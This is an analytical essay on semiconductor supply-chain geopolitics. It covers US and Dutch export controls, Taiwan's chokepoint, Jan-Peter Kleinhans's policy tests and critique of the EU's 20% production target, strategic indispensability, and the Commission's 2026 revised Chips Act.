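A phone processor is weak evidence about AI chips, though, because AI chips are much larger. In Rhodium Group's example, about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on a wafer. If 20 random defects each ruin a different chip, 580 still work, a yield of 97%. Nvidia's A100 is eight times larger, so only 66 fit on the same wafer, and the same 20 defects leave 46, a yield of 70%. Multi-patterning on older lithography machines causes more defects, which lowers the yield of large chips most. The controls therefore make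 Chinese AI chips slower and more expensive to produce, but not impossible.

Beijing wanted self-reliance before the controls, but Chinese fabs began to buy domestic equipment in larger amounts only around 2020, after the first bans. This supports Kleinhans's view that restrictions speed up substitution. It doesn't show that the restrictions were a mistake. Kleinhans was thinking in decades, while a government that cares mainly about the next five years of AI might accept faster substitution.

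Since then, Washington has followed neither strategy consistently. Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson*, an interview with a trade-policy analyst, opens by noting that the Trump administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls on China. In 2025 the administration restricted sales of EDA software to Chinese customers, then lifted the restriction later that year. Such a short restriction can hardly slow Chinese chip design, but it gives every Chinese designer a reason to try a domestic vendor.

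### Can a middle power use its chokepoint?

This assumes that the country with the chokepoint can decide how to use it. Dylan tested that assumption by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks over immersion machines. The Netherlands should have leverage from a chokepoint if any medium-sized country does.

The Dutch did less well than it first appeared. They delayed their controls until mid-2023, and ASML kept selling to China for months afterwards, but the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch also revoked some of ASML's licences after American officials complained about how much it was shipping. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over some older immersion machines even if they contained no American parts. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024.

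The United States had a stronger tool throughout, the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. The former US officials said they had held back mostly out of respect for the alliance, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and depends on American technology in many other ways, so a Dutch embargo would have hurt ASML at least as much as its American customers.

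Dylan concludes that a weaker country has leverage over a stronger one only if the stronger country can't easily replace the product and would lose more from a cut-off, and the weaker country can withstand retaliation, including in other areas such as finance and defence. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

The interviews cover one negotiation, and former officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them. The case also concerns Dutch leverage over Washington, while Kleinhans wrote mostly about leverage over Beijing. The two are connected because the Netherlands must be able to offer China continued sales as well as threaten to stop them, and since 2023 it has needed American consent to make that offer. Kleinhans and Lee came close to saying this in 2024, when they wrote that US policy constrained Europe's options and urged Europe to agree on "red lines" with Washington.

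guywj adds that European governments have little practice in getting private companies to serve a national strategy. The Dutch had trouble even with ASML, whose sales to China in 2023 surprised them. Kleinhans had given the commission a similar warning in 2022, that governments can set incentives but companies make the chips.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most valuable chokepoint and the most to lose. Chinese companies need its foundries. UNISOC's best phone chip in 2023, for example, used TSMC's 6-nanometre process. A war that stopped TSMC's fabs would hurt China too, which in principle gives Beijing a reason to avoid one.

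Taiwan's position is weak by Dylan's conditions, however. China would find TSMC very hard to replace, but Taiwan would probably suffer more from a break in trade than China would, and its ability to withstand Chinese escalation is in doubt. Russia's example suggests that a government set on war may accept very large economic losses.

American controls weaken Taiwan's position further. In October 2023 the United States blacklisted the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, which jeopardized their access to foundries such as TSMC. Each time a Chinese company loses TSMC as a supplier, Beijing has less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stop. American companies still rely on Taiwan for the most advanced chips and for many older ones. Rhodium Group expected Taiwan to have 39% of the world's foundry capacity at 20 to 45 nanometres by about 2028. Taiwan's chokepoint therefore probably gives Washington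 a stronger reason to defend the island than it gives Beijing to leave it alone.

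## What mutual dependence means for resilience and for Europe's chip policy

If no country can make advanced chips alone, self-sufficiency is the wrong goal for chip policy. In their 2020 primer, Kleinhans and Baisakova gave policymakers three other goals to consider: keeping access to foreign suppliers, gaining leverage from domestic companies' strengths, and making the whole chain more resilient. These goals can conflict. ASML's monopoly gives Europe some leverage, but it also means a fire at one company could delay new fabs everywhere.

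Kleinhans later added a way to judge individual measures. Kleinhans and Lee (2021), in *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*, looked at Europe's reliance on Chinese chip companies from three angles. Six months later Kleinhans recommended the same three tests to the US–China commission:

- **National security:** does the measure secure chips for the armed forces, or keep technology with military uses from an adversary?
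- **Global supply-chain resilience:** does it remove single points of failure, or help the chain recover faster from shocks such as natural disasters?
- **Technological competitiveness:** does it help domestic companies keep developing new technology?

He warned that a government will struggle to coordinate with allies and to win industry support if it doesn't say which of these goals it is pursuing.

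### Packaging and gas reserves

Kleinhans applied the tests to two measures. One was moving chip packaging out of China, which together with Taiwan had about 60% of the world's capacity. This would help national security, because it is easier to hide a backdoor or "kill switch" in a chip during packaging than during fabrication. It may also help competitiveness, because advanced packaging is growing in importance. But Kleinhans expected little gain in resilience, because packaging was less geographically concentrated than leading-edge fabrication. He preferred moving it to allied or nearby countries, because he doubted that packaging could be profitable in the United States, given its low margins and the high cost of labour there.

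The other measure was a reserve of the gases that fabs use. Neon and xenon came mainly from Ukraine and Russia, and helium from Russia and Qatar. Unlike the first measure, a reserve would make supply more resilient, especially if companies shared it and its cost, but it wouldn't make those companies more competitive. Kleinhans saw no national security benefit either, because nobody can tamper with a chip through the gases used to make it.

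The tests are useful, but two of these verdicts are questionable. Kleinhans's own definition of national security includes a reliable supply of chips for the armed forces, and a gas reserve would help with that if it kept fabs running. He probably also underrated how much moving packaging would improve resilience. Even if the world has plenty of packaging plants, one company's chips may all pass through a single plant, as Nexperia's customers found when Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant.

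Europe has the same weakness. In *Europe's dependence on Chinese semiconductor manufacturing*, Kleinhans and Lee complained that European governments had encouraged new fabs but paid very little attention to packaging.

### What caused the shortages, and who should pay

The chip shortages that began in 2020 forced most European carmakers to stop production for a time. Several shortages happened at once, in different production steps and supplier markets, and for different reasons. Kleinhans blamed a large share of them on poor purchasing and management decisions by the industries that buy chips. He told the commission that a common explanation, that Europe and the United States had come to depend too much on Asia, was "simply not true". Fabs couldn't make up for the buyers' mistakes because they had almost no spare capacity. Idle equipment is so expensive that American, European and Taiwanese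 owners all have the same incentive to keep it running all the time.

Kleinhans also went a little too far in saying that more fabs in the United States would not have eased the carmakers' shortage. He reported that capacity was tightest at 40 to 180 nanometres, the range used for many car chips, so extra fabs in that range would presumably have helped, though just as much in Malaysia as in the United States. Concentration in one region can still make a shortage worse, and Kleinhans cited the severe disruption caused by Shanghai's Covid lockdown.

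Kleinhans blamed buyers for much of the problem, so he wanted them to help solve it. He thought carmakers and electronics companies should hold larger stocks instead of relying on just-in-time delivery. They should also ask for chips from an allied supply chain and pay extra for them. Governments buy too few chips to create this demand themselves. They bought around 30% of all chips in the 1960s, but by 2022 governments and armed forces together accounted for about 1%. Subsidies can shorten the time a fab takes to break even by more than a year, but the fab still needs customers. Kleinhans thought that government efforts to diversify would fail in the long term without demand from buyers.

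Kleinhans didn't say what would make buyers demand chips from safer sources. A carmaker that pays more for them is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, at least until the next shortage. Western chip companies themselves put many of their newer plants in China, Malaysia and Singapore to save money, and cost is still a reason to build there.

### The 20% target

European policy concentrated on building fabs instead. In July 2020 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, called for Europe to make processors at 2 to 3 nanometres and reach 20% of world capacity by value. Kleinhans points out that this was well before any sign of a global shortage, and a month after members of the US Congress introduced a chip subsidy bill. In March 2021 the European Commission made 20% of world production its goal for 2030, and it repeated the goal in the EU Chips Act, which came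 into force in September 2023.

An American industry report supported the idea by claiming that Europe had 44% of the world's chip capacity in the 1990s. Kleinhans replied that Europe's share had never exceeded 15% in the previous 40 years. The report had counted only fabs above a certain size that used larger wafers, which made the decline look much steeper than it was.

His objection to the policy goes back to *The Lack of Semiconductor Manufacturing in Europe*, a 2021 paper whose subtitle calls the 2-nanometre fab "a bad investment". By 2024 he was arguing against any target for Europe's share of production, however advanced the chips. He thought such targets could make sense for steel or vaccines, where one factory's output can replace another's, but not for chips. His example was an AI data centre, which needs AI processors, memory chips and power chips, among others. TSMC makes nearly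 all of the most advanced AI processors in Taiwan, but Taiwan has very little capacity for cutting-edge memory or for modern power chips made of silicon carbide or gallium nitride. So even Taiwan, the world's leading foundry country, couldn't equip a data centre from its own fabs.

The same is true of cars and phones. A manufacturer can't finish a product if even a few of its chips are missing, so doubling Europe's share of production would still leave most products dependent on foreign fabs. European fabs would still rely on foreign supplies and Asian packaging.

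Kleinhans objected to the 20% target because a percentage gives no basis for choosing which fabs to build, and because reaching it would do little to meet any of his three tests. He did not oppose subsidising fabs.

The 20% target is ambiguous. Kleinhans treats it as a share of production capacity, but notes that the Commission's 2024 progress report measured revenue across the value chain. The Commission's latest figure, less than 10%, counts only the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, including makers of equipment and materials. A foreign-owned fab in Dresden therefore adds nothing directly to Europe's share, while ASML's sales of machines to Taiwan increase it. By this measure, Europe can move towards the target by strengthening its suppliers, as Kleinhans wants, although politicians have presented the target as a reason to build fabs.

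### Strategic indispensability

Kleinhans's alternative comes from Japan, whose economic security strategy aims for "strategic indispensability". The Japanese government wants domestic companies to hold positions that others can't do without, so that foreign governments find it harder to coerce Japan. His example is JSR, a leading maker of photoresists. The state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought JSR for about $6 billion and took it off the stock market to strengthen Japan's chip materials industry.

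The takeover is an example of the policy, but in 2024 it was too recent to show whether it had made JSR harder to replace. Still, indispensability is a more useful measure for a government than its share of world production. Kleinhans suggested judging Japan by whether it gains more market-leading suppliers that the rest of the chain needs. He also wanted EU policymakers to pay more attention to reverse dependencies.

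Governments can't do this without officials who know the industry. By August 2023, more than 140 people worked in the US Commerce Department's chips office. The law that funded the office let the department spend up to 2% of the law's $53 billion, about $1 billion, on staff, data and analysis. Kleinhans counted only "two handfuls" of people working on chips full-time at the Commission's digital directorate. Germany was preparing to give more than €20 billion to a few fab projects without having written "a single page" of chip strategy.

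The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, because the American office was distributing subsidies, and in Europe national governments do much of that work. But most of those governments had few or no officials who dealt only with chips. Kleinhans didn't think any of them needed hundreds, but he wanted each government to map its own chip industry, decide why it was supporting that industry, and discuss its work with a small group of other governments.

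### Are car chips a European chokepoint?

Car chips are an obvious candidate for making Europe more indispensable. A car with a combustion engine needed about 160 chips by one estimate, while a highly automated electric car may need 400 or more. In Rühlig's 2024 volume on reverse dependency, Lee and Kleinhans asked whether Europe's position in this market was a chokepoint for China.

Europe's market shares in car chips look promising. In 2022 the leading European companies, including Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Bosch, had just over half of world sales in each of three types of car chip: sensors, microcontrollers (small chips that control functions such as braking) and power chips. Domestic suppliers met only an estimated 10% or so of China's demand for car chips, according to Chinese industry figures. Executives at SAIC, a large state-owned carmaker, put the company's share of Chinese-made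 chips at 7%. Newcomers also have to pass demanding safety and reliability tests before carmakers will buy from them.

Lee and Kleinhans nevertheless concluded that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up. Most car chips use older processes that Chinese fabs can already run and that US export controls largely don't cover. China made almost 60% of the world's electric vehicles in 2022, which gives its chip companies plenty of local customers. Some of those customers also make their own chips. According to one Chinese market report, the carmaker BYD increased its share of China's market for power chips in electric passenger cars from 21% to 28% between 2022 and 2023, while Infineon's fell from 22.6% to about 9%. Such estimates are rough, but errors in them are unlikely to account for all of so large a drop.

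A cut-off would also hurt Europe more than China. European chipmakers would lose a major market, and Beijing could retaliate through the many other parts of the electric-vehicle supply chain that Chinese firms dominate. Lee and Kleinhans therefore advised against using car chips as leverage. They ruled out freezing China's progress and thought Europe had little chance of influencing it. They rated the feasibility of a more modest aim, making a break too costly for China, as "medium". That rating seems generous, given their own judgement that the damage to European suppliers would outweigh any short-term harm to Chinese carmakers.

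This is awkward for Kleinhans's wider argument, because a strategy of indispensability needs positions that will last. Later in 2024 he still listed the world's dependence on European chips for electric vehicles among the strengths that give Europe leverage. That described the market accurately at the time, but he and Lee had just argued that Europe's position probably wouldn't last.

### Insurance against losing Taiwan

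The best argument for local fabs is that they would be insurance if a war or blockade cut Europe off from Taiwan, and Kleinhans's case against the 20% target does not refute it. A European fab would still rely on imports, but it could get most of its wafers, chemicals and machines from Japan, the United States and Europe itself, and it could send the processed wafers to Malaysia for packaging. Europe would then depend on several countries, which is less dangerous than depending on Taiwan alone.

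A European fab works as insurance only if it makes the chips that European companies need. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics outsource some of their microcontrollers to foundries, and modern car microcontrollers mostly use processes of 20 to 40 nanometres. A European fab for these would protect carmakers much better than a 2-nanometre one. Because engineers design each chip for a particular foundry's process, the fab would work best if the foundry that already makes the chips ran it. This fits Kleinhans's resilience test, since TSMC is a potential single point of failure. The argument justifies building particular fabs, which Kleinhans never ruled out, but it doesn't justify a target for Europe's share of world chip production.

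Indispensability doesn't supply chips in a crisis. It may deter a government from cutting Europe off, but it can't prevent an earthquake or replace fabs destroyed in a war. Even against a hostile government, it works slowly. Kleinhans and Lee expected fabs to keep running for months without ASML's spare parts, while a carmaker with no stocks has to stop as soon as one essential chip runs out. Europe would need stocks and alternative suppliers for those months. Kleinhans also recommended these, but companies have to pay for them in advance, however much leverage their governments have.

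### The revised Chips Act

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act on 3 June 2026. In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), one of the stated aims is to increase the EU's "indispensability, resilience and prosperity" in semiconductors. The Commission's announcement, which the market research firm Yole Group reposted, also describes the EU as "an indispensable player in the value chain". The proposal itself is more mixed:

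| Kleinhans's position | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| A share of world production should not guide policy | Keeps the 2030 target |
| A 2-nanometre fab in Europe is a bad investment | Gives the highest priority to a leading-edge facility for AI and other chips |
| Fab subsidies alone neglect design and packaging | Lets projects in design, materials, equipment, circuit boards and advanced packaging qualify for support as the first of their kind |
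| Chip buyers must create demand | Lets public buyers in critical sectors consider security of supply as well as price, and promotes new data centres |
| Governments need lasting knowledge of the value chain | Sets up a platform where companies share aggregated supply data |

The broader scope is the clearest move toward Kleinhans's position. Others had reached similar conclusions about the first Act. Patrice Audibert, in the European Parliament research service's briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026), describes the 2023 law as too focused on building huge factories, with too little attention to advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. Philippe Notton told Science|Business that the law had mostly helped established companies expand their fabs, though he runs the chip designer SiPearl, which stands to gain from more support for design.

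The measures to raise demand are weaker than they look. Public buyers account for a tiny part of the chip market, and a rule for public tenders won't make a carmaker pay more. New data centres could matter more, but much of their demand will be for AI chips that Europe can't yet make.

None of this shows that Kleinhans changed the Commission's mind. Indispensability was a Japanese policy before he recommended it to Europe. The Commission gives its own reasons for acting, including the pandemic shortages, the Nexperia dispute, US–China rivalry and the rise of AI. All 27 member states had also called for a stronger Chips Act in September 2025.

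The EU's institutions are still considering the proposal. Ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026), and it has gone to the Parliament's industry committee. The European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, called for faster procedures and less paperwork in an opinion adopted on 2 December, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*.

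In 2024 Kleinhans predicted that a second Chips Act would probably change things "on paper, but not on the ground". It is too early to say whether he was right, but one of his complaints about the first Act, that he didn't see how anyone would know whether it had succeeded, still applies. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), by Josefina Capdevila Penalva, finds that the Commission's impact assessment for the second Act contains no operational objectives. The 2030 target remains, but the Commission expects its flagship leading-edge facility to begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033, too late to contribute much to that target.
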